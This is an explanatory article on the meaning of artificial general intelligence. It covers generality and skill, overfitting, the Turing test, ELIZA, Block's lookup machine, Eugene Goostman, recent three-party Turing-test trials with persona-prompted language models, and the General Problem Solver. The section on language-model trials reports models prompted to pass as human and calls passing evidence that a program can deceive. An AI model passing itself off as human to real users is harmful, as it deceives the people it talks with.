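# What people have meant by artificial general intelligence, and how the idea has been misunderstood

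## What "general" means when said of a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of intellectual tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is competent at one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Researchers have wanted to build a general machine since the 1950s, and many of the largest AI companies now treat it as a goal for the coming decade. They disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be, how well the machine must do them, and which people it should be compared with.

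Some of that dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because people use one term for different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares recent definitions of AGI and finds that the same system can qualify under one but not another. One definition is based on task performance, another on comparison with the mental profile of a well-educated adult, and a third on how efficiently the machine learns new skills. More test results alone will not settle disagreements that come from using different definitions.

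### Breadth and skill

"General" refers to breadth. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, separates generality from performance, which everyday talk of intelligence mixes. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level, and performance is how well it does a given task compared with people. The two measures form a table, and four familiar cases fall into different parts of it.

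| | Weaker than a skilled adult | As good as a skilled adult, or better |
|---|---|---|
| One task or a small family of tasks | A program with a few hand-written rules | Pocket calculator; chess engine |
| A wide range of tasks | Early language model, such as the ChatGPT of 2023 | Adult human |

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person, but does nothing else. The ChatGPT of 2023 could attempt almost any task that can be done in writing, but did most of them little better than an unskilled person would. The adult human is at the lower right partly by convention, because skilled adults are the yardstick. Any one adult lacks the skills for most trades, yet Morris and colleagues still count individual people as generally intelligent. They also place the calculator differently, on a bottom level called "No AI", because they don't count it as AI. Judged on skill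 alone, it belongs beside the chess engine.

The two dimensions are distinct, but generality depends on the performance bar. It is the range of tasks on which a system clears that bar, so the range shrinks when the bar goes up. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of September 2023 matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding but fell below that level on most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Such a model was general when measured against an unskilled adult but narrow when measured against a skilled one, so the same models appear in both columns of the DeepMind classification.

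The comparison group matters just as much. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could program better than half of that sample and still be worse than nearly every programmer.

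Breadth also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates it from 0 to 5, where 1 means mastery of a single task and 5 means the entire range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, gets a 1. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 2. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3, even though it would have lost every game of Go to AlphaGo.

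Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) tried to measure generality separately from skill in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They start with two imaginary test-takers who each answer 62.5 per cent of 24 questions correctly. The first gets some questions right in all six tasks, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, however, the second looks more general, because it does consistently well on the easy questions and worse on the hard ones, while the first gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

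Their measure uses ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. The system's capability is the area under that curve over all difficulties, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. Its generality is highest when the curve is a sharp step, meaning that the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. By this measure, a savant is capable without being general, while an assistant that can do a great many simple things and nothing harder is general without being very capable.

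This measure differs from the *g* factor of psychology, the statistical pattern by which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The *g* factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general one person or one machine is. The newer measure can be applied to an individual, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty. On one set of letter-series puzzles, a computer program was more capable but less general than a person, and on another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people. Neither result is evidence about tasks outside the test.

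Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that Wang still updates, lists four answers to the question of which problems a general machine should handle. The first is all problems, a goal that critics attack but that, according to Wang, no AGI researcher has proposed. The second, and the most common today, is all problems that humans can solve. The third is all computable problems, which leads to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer can run. Wang's own system, NARS, follows the fourth answer, which is that the machine can *try* any problem that can be represented to it, with no guarantee of success.

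In the table, more skill at chess moves a system to the right but leaves it in the same row, so the system is no more general. Yet people often hail an impressive result in one field as a first step towards general intelligence. They did so with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later with Watson, another IBM system. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls this a fallacy, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared it to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon.

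In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the technology ethicist Joanna Bryson points out that work on narrow goals such as games later helped to advance machine intelligence. This is compatible with the fact that Deep Blue's skill never spread beyond chess, because researchers can use what they learn from building one narrow system to build the next, broader one.

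### How a learning system is trained

Most modern AI systems get their abilities from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Course notes from Oregon State University describe a program that reads handwritten digits. Someone collects, say, 1,000 training images and labels each with the correct digit, from 0 to 9. The program contains many adjustable numbers, and at first its guesses are no better than chance. A training procedure compares each guess with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program gets most of the training images right.

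Success on the training images proves little by itself, since a program could achieve it by memorising them. The designers want the program to recognise digits it hasn't seen. To estimate how well it does this, they test it on a second batch of images, the test set, which isn't used in training. Success on examples outside the training set is called generalisation. The Oregon State notes compare the training set to a textbook and the test set to an exam, since a student who has memorised the whole book may still do badly on unseen questions.

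That failure is called overfitting. Google's *Overfitting*, a page from the company's machine learning course, illustrates it with a map of a forest where the healthy trees are mostly in the north-east and the sick ones mostly in the south-east. A boundary with enough twists sorts all but two of the trees correctly, but it gets many wrong in a new batch because its twists followed chance details of the first. Designers can often see overfitting begin when error on unseen examples, after falling for a time, starts to rise while error on the training examples keeps falling.

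A good test score supports a forecast about the world only if the test examples resemble what the system will encounter there and conditions don't change. Google's course gives the example of a streaming service that trains a model on ten years of viewing data, with hundreds of millions of examples, to predict which new shows will be popular over the next three years, a task at which the model will probably fail because tastes change.

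The score also means little if the test questions were in the training material. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may include published exams and their answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions that no system could have been trained on.

Generalisation is easy to confuse with generality, but a system can handle new cases of one task without being able to do other tasks. The digit reader may cope with the handwriting of thousands of strangers and still be unable to read a letter or add two digits it has just recognised. AlphaGo met unfamiliar positions in almost every game and handled them superbly, but it could play only Go. Its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which makes it broader than Deep Blue, though *AI as IA* (2025) still classes both AlphaZero and Deep Blue as narrow.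 AlphaZero also trained separately for each game, so the training method was more general than any of the players it produced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaGo from superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) goes further and separates skill from intelligence. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, designers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it barely generalises. Chollet would therefore measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this view, mastering many tasks would not establish that a system has general intelligence.

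### Three misunderstandings that recur

People arguing about general intelligence in machines sometimes misquote others. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is famous for the line "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but his *CV* gives the original, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its intelligence and so must find another word for whatever a machine or an animal can do. The correction relies on Tesler's memory of an old remark, though nobody is better placed to explain what he meant.

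In other cases one term covers two ideas. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Many later writers use it for a machine with broad abilities, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) records both senses. Suppose one person says "strong AI" is impossible, meaning that no program will ever be conscious, and another expects it within ten years, meaning software that can do any office job. They could both be right, even though they appear to contradict each other.

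The last misunderstanding is to confuse intelligence with the tasks or tests used as signs of it. Mitchell's example is a set of language tests called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Programs overtook the human scores on tests of this kind, and a headline announced that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. The human scores typically came from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The tests covered only limited versions of the skill in their name, and on many such tests programs could find the right answers through statistical patterns in the questions. Language models have improved enormously since then, but the score was weak evidence of understanding at the time.

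### The names in order

The 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" was already about intelligence as a whole. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) recounts its claim that any feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Wang writes that many AGI researchers see "AGI" as simply the original "AI", renamed to distinguish it from work on single problems. The names also overlap in use. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote of "strong AI" or "human-level artificial intelligence" and did not use "AGI".

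"Superintelligence" has no fixed threshold either. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every individual human at a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

| Date | Name | Who used it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
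| 1950 | Machine intelligence | Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* takes up the question of whether machines can think |
| 1955 | Artificial intelligence | John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for the new field; at the Dartmouth workshop a year later some scientists preferred "complex information processing" |
| 1980 | Strong AI | John Searle, for the claim that a programmed computer can have a mind |
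| By the 1990s | Human-level AI | Various authors, for a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks; the phrase was close to taboo until about 2004–2007, by Wang's account |
| 1997 and 2001 | Artificial general intelligence | Mark Gubrud, writing on military technology; then Shane Legg, independently, as a book title |
| 2014 | Superintelligence | Nick Bostrom, whose book of that name popularised an older word for an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field |

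## Conversation as a test of intelligence

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game that is still the best-known test of machine intelligence. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those had to follow ordinary usage, the proper method would be an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. He almost immediately replaced the question with one about the game, because he could state that question in fairly unambiguous words.

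### The imitation game

In the first version, the players are a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing. The answers arrive by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices.

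Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part as in the game between a man and a woman. The test compares these two error rates and sets no fixed score. If interrogators misjudged the man and the woman in 40 per cent of games, a machine would do well by fooling them about 40 per cent of the time.

The paper describes the game loosely. A few pages later, the machine's opponent is a man, and Turing never makes clear whether the machine should then pretend to be a woman or simply a human being. In most later versions, the interrogator only has to tell a person from a machine.

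Typed conversation also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the interrogator can't mark a machine down for its looks. And it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The game can therefore test breadth as well as skill, provided that interrogators ask about a wide range of subjects.

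Turing considered it a very strong objection that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it loses the game. A man pretending to be a computer would likewise lose, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away immediately, even though he can think. Turing replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. On his account, success would count in a machine's favour even though failure would prove little about whether it could think.

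### How a forecast became a pass mark

The numbers that people now attach to the test come from a later part of the paper, where Turing sets out his own beliefs. He expected that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

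Turing's 70 per cent figure was a prediction of how far programmers would have got by about 2000. It would be a strange pass mark, because an interrogator who guesses between two players is right half the time, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time still identifies the machine more often than not. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, makes the same distinction between Turing's prediction and his criterion.

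Other writers have described Turing's proposal less precisely. According to *Understanding Is a Process*, Turing thought that a machine would be able to pass his test by 2000. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* credits him with arguing that a machine can think if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person, although he had offered the test as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. *AI and its consequences for the written word* calls the test "something of a gold standard" for assessing machine intelligence.

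Turing may not have meant the game to be taken as seriously as it has been. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered the paper more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy. Gandy recalled that Turing wanted to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines, and that he wrote the paper quickly and read passages aloud to him with a smile and sometimes a giggle. This is one friend's memory, but it fits a paper that leaves many of the game's rules unsettled.

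### ELIZA and the secretary

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a very simple program that could hold a typed conversation. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked in *ELIZA*, hoping readers would stop finding it marvellous once they understood it.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence from left to right for words on a list of keywords. Some keywords rank higher than others, and the program drops one if it later finds another that ranks higher. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts.

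One template matches any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". It cuts the sentence "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule for the reply drops the first part and puts the third between "What makes you think I" and "you", so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat a made-up verb the same way, because the rule doesn't depend on what the word means.

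In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". Later she types that her father is afraid of everybody, and the program responds with a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. She answers "Bullies". ELIZA has no keyword for that word, so it falls back on the earlier remark it had stored and responds with a question about whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. A reader may take the question for insight, as if a therapist had connected the boyfriend with the father.

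Weizenbaum made the program talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the background knowledge and reasoning that seem to be behind the reply.

Weizenbaum's best-known story about ELIZA concerns his secretary. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that she had watched him work on ELIZA for many months and so surely knew that it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that very brief contact with a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

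Berry and Ciston (2024), who study the history of ELIZA, compare this with Weizenbaum's 1967 version, in which his secretary first asked permission to talk to the system and then asked whether he would mind leaving. Later writers often treat her as the "young lady" in the published conversation. One person who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told Berry and Ciston that the two were the same woman, but they could not confirm it. They also found a draft of the conversation from March 1965 with different wording, and signs that someone had tidied the text for print.

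In both of Weizenbaum's tellings, she knew she was typing to a program, though people sometimes retell the story as if it had fooled her. He doesn't report what she wrote or what she believed about the program. Wanting her employer out of the room doesn't by itself show delusion, since a person might want the same privacy while writing a diary. The anecdote doesn't establish "delusional thinking", but it does support the smaller point that people can treat a conversation with a program as private and worth having while knowing that it is a program.

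The broader tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together. It is a serious problem for Turing's game because the result depends on the interrogator's judgment.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block cited the secretary's request as a reminder of how gullible people can be, and thought it silly to tie the nature of intelligence to their verdicts. But his main argument doesn't involve a judge. He began by letting his opponents define intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He also granted that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

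1. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. A very large team with enough time could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep them consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could use the list. The interrogator types a sentence, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.
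4. This machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could type, so by the definition it is intelligent.
5. All it does, however, is look up lines that its programmers wrote. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The definition is therefore false. Sensible conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

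The machine is like a student who has memorised the answers to every possible exam. Block objects only to certain ways of producing an answer, whereas John Searle's Chinese room argument, published the year before, was aimed at computer programs in general.

Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He started from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's test needs about 100 sentences, the number of conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Block replied that his argument still held because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

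That answer defends his conclusion but also limits it. A real machine that passes an hour of free questioning can't be working from a complete table of replies, so its success is still evidence of some other process, possibly an intelligent one. Block suspected that a much smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might be enough to match real people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Only experiments could show whether it would.

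One could also amend the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it both replies sensibly and avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that averting this explosion is the task of intelligence. Block welcomed the amendment because it concedes his point that a definition of intelligence must refer to what happens inside the machine.

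Block rejected another objection, that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argued that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, much as a child's is. His table is more like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. By this standard, today's language models are not Block machines, since they learn from text and can produce sentences that nobody wrote. His example therefore doesn't settle whether they are intelligent.

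*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, Block's example no longer shows that inner workings matter. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) defends the Turing test by arguing that in practice we all use some form of it on each other, since nobody can become another creature to check whether it has a mind. Block could accept this, since he agreed that we normally judge intelligence by behaviour and claimed only that behaviour can mislead us.

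### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (June 2014) announced that a program had passed the test for the first time. The university had held a contest at the Royal Society in London with thirty judges and five programs. Each judge had five sessions of five minutes, typing to a person and a program at the same time, for 300 conversations in all. The winner, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and convinced ten of the thirty judges that it was human.

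The announcement turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark by defining a pass as being mistaken for a human more than 30 per cent of the time. The program only narrowly cleared this mark. If one of the ten judges who took it for a human had decided otherwise, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent and failed. Taken at face value, the result roughly fulfils the forecast, fourteen years late. It falls far short of showing that judges couldn't tell the program from a person, because two-thirds of them were not convinced.

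Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the boy's age and nationality masked odd replies. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* listed the AI researcher Murray Shanahan among the experts who rejected the claim. Vladimir Veselov, who created the program, was open about the design. A 13-year-old boy can claim to know anything, and nobody is surprised when he doesn't. ELIZA's role as a therapist had excused its ignorance in the same way.

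### The trials with language models

Large language models did much better. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with a partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, they were right only 60 per cent of the time.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran more controlled trials of this kind. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that people took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which used five-minute conversations, the figures were 54 per cent for GPT-4, 22 per cent for ELIZA and 67 per cent for real people. Interrogators in the 2024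 trial talked to one partner at a time, so they could not compare the machine with a human side by side.

Their next trials returned to Turing's three-player format. They circulated the first results in 2025 and the final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the following year. An interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a program at once, for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from the online research platform Prolific, completed 1,023 games. Some of the language models had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona prompt telling them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later trial with other Prolific workers, games lasted fifteen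 minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the program over the real person. Guessing would produce 50.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
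| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human, and all three models with a persona passed. Careless interrogators would produce the same result, so ELIZA served as a check. In the five-minute games, interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA about three times in four, which suggests they were attentive enough to catch a weak program.

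Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of the five-minute games, more than it needed to pass. A program can't be more human than a person, but Jones and Bergen explain that it may better match what interrogators expect of people than a given person does. Expectations about machines also helped ELIZA, which some interrogators chose because they found it sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

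The persona prompt made a large difference, so the models may have won through superficial tricks of style. But Jones and Bergen argue that slang alone could not make a program seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. They concede that people told to play the same character might have done as well as GPT-4.5. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen added that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

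A pass of this kind shows that ordinary people cannot reliably tell the program from a human stranger in five to fifteen minutes of typed chat. It is also direct evidence that the program can deceive, but it is weak evidence of intelligence, mainly because interrogators rarely tested for it. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. A program that displayed everything it knew would probably fail, so researchers who want to measure reasoning use other tests.

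Two trials changed the rules further. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone judged whether the others were human, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish and expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that such models learn from. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

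This model had written its own role prompt from the instructions that the human players received, which suggests that the weakness Bergen described has shrunk. But with only 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could still be about two in three. The trial also had no weak program like ELIZA to show that the judges could catch one. Many judges relied on language and took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but they were wrong more often than right when they did.

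Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, so the result depends as much on the judges as on the model. Segersven and another colleague had earlier run a trial among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

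## The first programs meant to solve any problem

Turing's game tests a machine by its answers and doesn't specify how it should produce them. In the 1950s, a few American researchers thought a machine could do so with a general method of reasoning. They supposed that reasoning works in much the same way on any subject, so someone who had programmed the method once could use it on logic, puzzles and everyday plans. On this view, a machine is general because of its method, and people can add the facts about each subject afterwards.

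### The Dartmouth conjecture

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from a broader assumption in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make a significant advance in a single summer, at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956.

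The conjecture doesn't mention a general method, and it could be true even if intelligence were many unrelated skills, each needing its own program. The proposal lists seven topics as separate problems, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and randomness.

The proposal also doesn't define intelligence, though people often quote a line as its definition. The line describes the problem as getting a machine to do what "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". In the version of the typescript that carries this line, it appears only on a mailing list at the end. That list is later than the 1955 proposal, because it includes people who had already attended the workshop. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, quotes the line together with the proposal but adds in a footnote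 that Ray Solomonoff's copy lacked it. The line would apply equally to a program with one human skill and a program with all of them.

### How the General Problem Solver worked

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the workshop with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in formal logic. They had written it with the programmer Cliff Shaw, and they saw such programs as theories of human thinking. But each theory was narrow. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a program describes one organism in one class of situations, and that someone has to modify it when either changes.

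The General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began in 1957, was their attempt to isolate the part that could stay the same. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described it in thirty pages at the end of the following year. The program's core contained the method, and a separate description, the task environment, told it about the problem in hand. That description had four main parts:

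- the states a problem can be in, including the one at the start and the one wanted at the end, which is the goal;
- the operators, which are the permitted ways of changing one state into another;
- the kinds of difference that can exist between two states, ranked by importance;
- a table showing which operators affect which differences.

The method, called means-ends analysis, works backwards from what is missing. In one of the trio's own illustrations, a parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and so the parent begins by telephoning the shop. GPS did this with three procedures that could call one another:

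1. To turn one state into another, compare them. If they match, stop. Otherwise choose the most important difference, reduce it, and compare again.
2. To reduce a difference, find an operator in the table that affects it, and try to apply that operator.
3. To apply an operator, check whether the current state meets its conditions. If it doesn't, reduce that difference first.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle small enough to work by hand. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) also uses it to explain problem states. Three discs are stacked on peg A, with the large one at the bottom, the medium one in the middle and the small one on top. The solver must get all three to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on a smaller one. The only operator moves a disc from one peg to another, and it can be applied only when every smaller disc is on the third peg. The largest misplaced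 disc ranks as the most important difference.

At the start, the most important difference is that the large disc is on A instead of C. The solver can move it to C only when the other two discs are on B. It handles the medium disc first because that is the larger of the two, and moving it to B requires the small disc to be on C. Nothing blocks the small disc, so the solver moves it to C and then returns to the goals it had put aside, starting with the most recent.

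| Move | Reason | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | small, medium, large | | |
| 1. Small to C | Frees the medium disc to go to B | medium, large | | small |
| 2. Medium to B | Uncovers the large disc | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small to B | Clears C for the large disc | large | small, medium | |
| 4. Large to C | Removes the most important difference | | small, medium | large |
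| 5. Small to A | Frees the medium disc to go to C | small | medium | large |
| 6. Medium to C | Removes the next difference | small | | medium, large |
| 7. Small to C | Removes the last difference | | | small, medium, large |

Seven moves is the minimum, and the solver never had to guess. None of the three procedures refers to discs or pegs, so they could work on a different puzzle. But the solver's success depended heavily on the ranking, which a person supplied. A solver with the opposite ranking would move the small disc to C first and then have to remove it to make room for the others.

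### Eleven tasks and what people had to encode

George Ernst and Newell reported the fullest test of the program's breadth in their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They tested a revised version on eleven kinds of task. Seven were puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals crossing a river, a father and two sons crossing another, a monkey trying to reach bananas, measuring water with jugs, turning over three coins, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were completing a series of letters, parsing sentences, integrating mathematical expressions and proving a theorem in logic. Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no route crosses each of the Königsberg bridges exactly once, so GPS could not find one.

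Someone had to write a new description for every task. For the monkey, it covered the positions of the animal, the box and the bananas, along with operators for walking, pushing the box, climbing and grasping. For integration, the operators included standard integrals like those listed in textbooks. For parsing, they were rules of grammar. Ernst and Newell also had to extend the program's notation so that it could express new tasks while staying simple enough for GPS to detect the differences.

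People did much of the thinking before the program started. Someone who encodes the river puzzle as a count of missionaries and cannibals on each bank has already decided that their names, the weather and the width of the river don't matter. McCarthy later imagined a person who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. GPS could not have produced this solution, because nobody had given it an operator for bridges.

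Still, the program worked on eleven tasks without needing a new method for each. In the terms used earlier, it had breadth without much skill, which was a deliberate choice by Ernst and Newell. But the tasks were small and all had the same form, with a definite start, a goal the program could recognise and a complete list of permitted moves. Problems such as deciding whom to trust or what to study don't have that form.

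### Dreyfus on first steps

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who made the argument about the monkey in the tree, first attacked this research while working for its sponsor, the RAND Corporation. According to Brey (2001), RAND, a research organisation where Newell and Shaw had worked, hired Dreyfus as a consultant through his brother Stuart. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) accepted that programs had solved some simple problems, but he disputed researchers' inference that a program could in time reproduce any kind of thinking.

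That inference also assumes that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". If so, a program that solves puzzles is an early step toward one that can do everything else, and more of the same work will bring it closer. But if the activities differ in kind, the others may require a different approach. Dreyfus drew a comparison with alchemists, who had real success in extracting mercury from what looked like dirt and took it as a sign that they would turn lead into gold.

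Dreyfus doubted the premise because he thought people notice what matters in a situation before they start to search, and rely on context to tolerate ambiguity. A chess master, for example, doesn't find a promising move by counting through the alternatives. GPS's programmers had separated the essential from the inessential in advance, so its success wasn't evidence that a machine could do this.

Newell and Simon rejected the report, and Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered it at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert complained that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm could do something, he took that as a reason to believe that none could. This is a good reply to Dreyfus's stronger claim, that digital computers would never manage certain kinds of thinking. Chess programs later beat the best human players,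 largely by search.

It doesn't refute Dreyfus's weaker claim, which was that nobody had shown solving puzzles to be a step toward ordinary understanding. The burden of proof was on those who cited the puzzles as progress. Systems that now handle a wide range of language tasks didn't develop from the General Problem Solver, but learned to do so from huge amounts of text.

### Search that grows too fast

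In the early 1970s, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, asked the hydrodynamicist Sir James Lighthill to assess AI. His survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with comments by four other scientists. Lighthill thought one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had not faced up to the combinatorial explosion.

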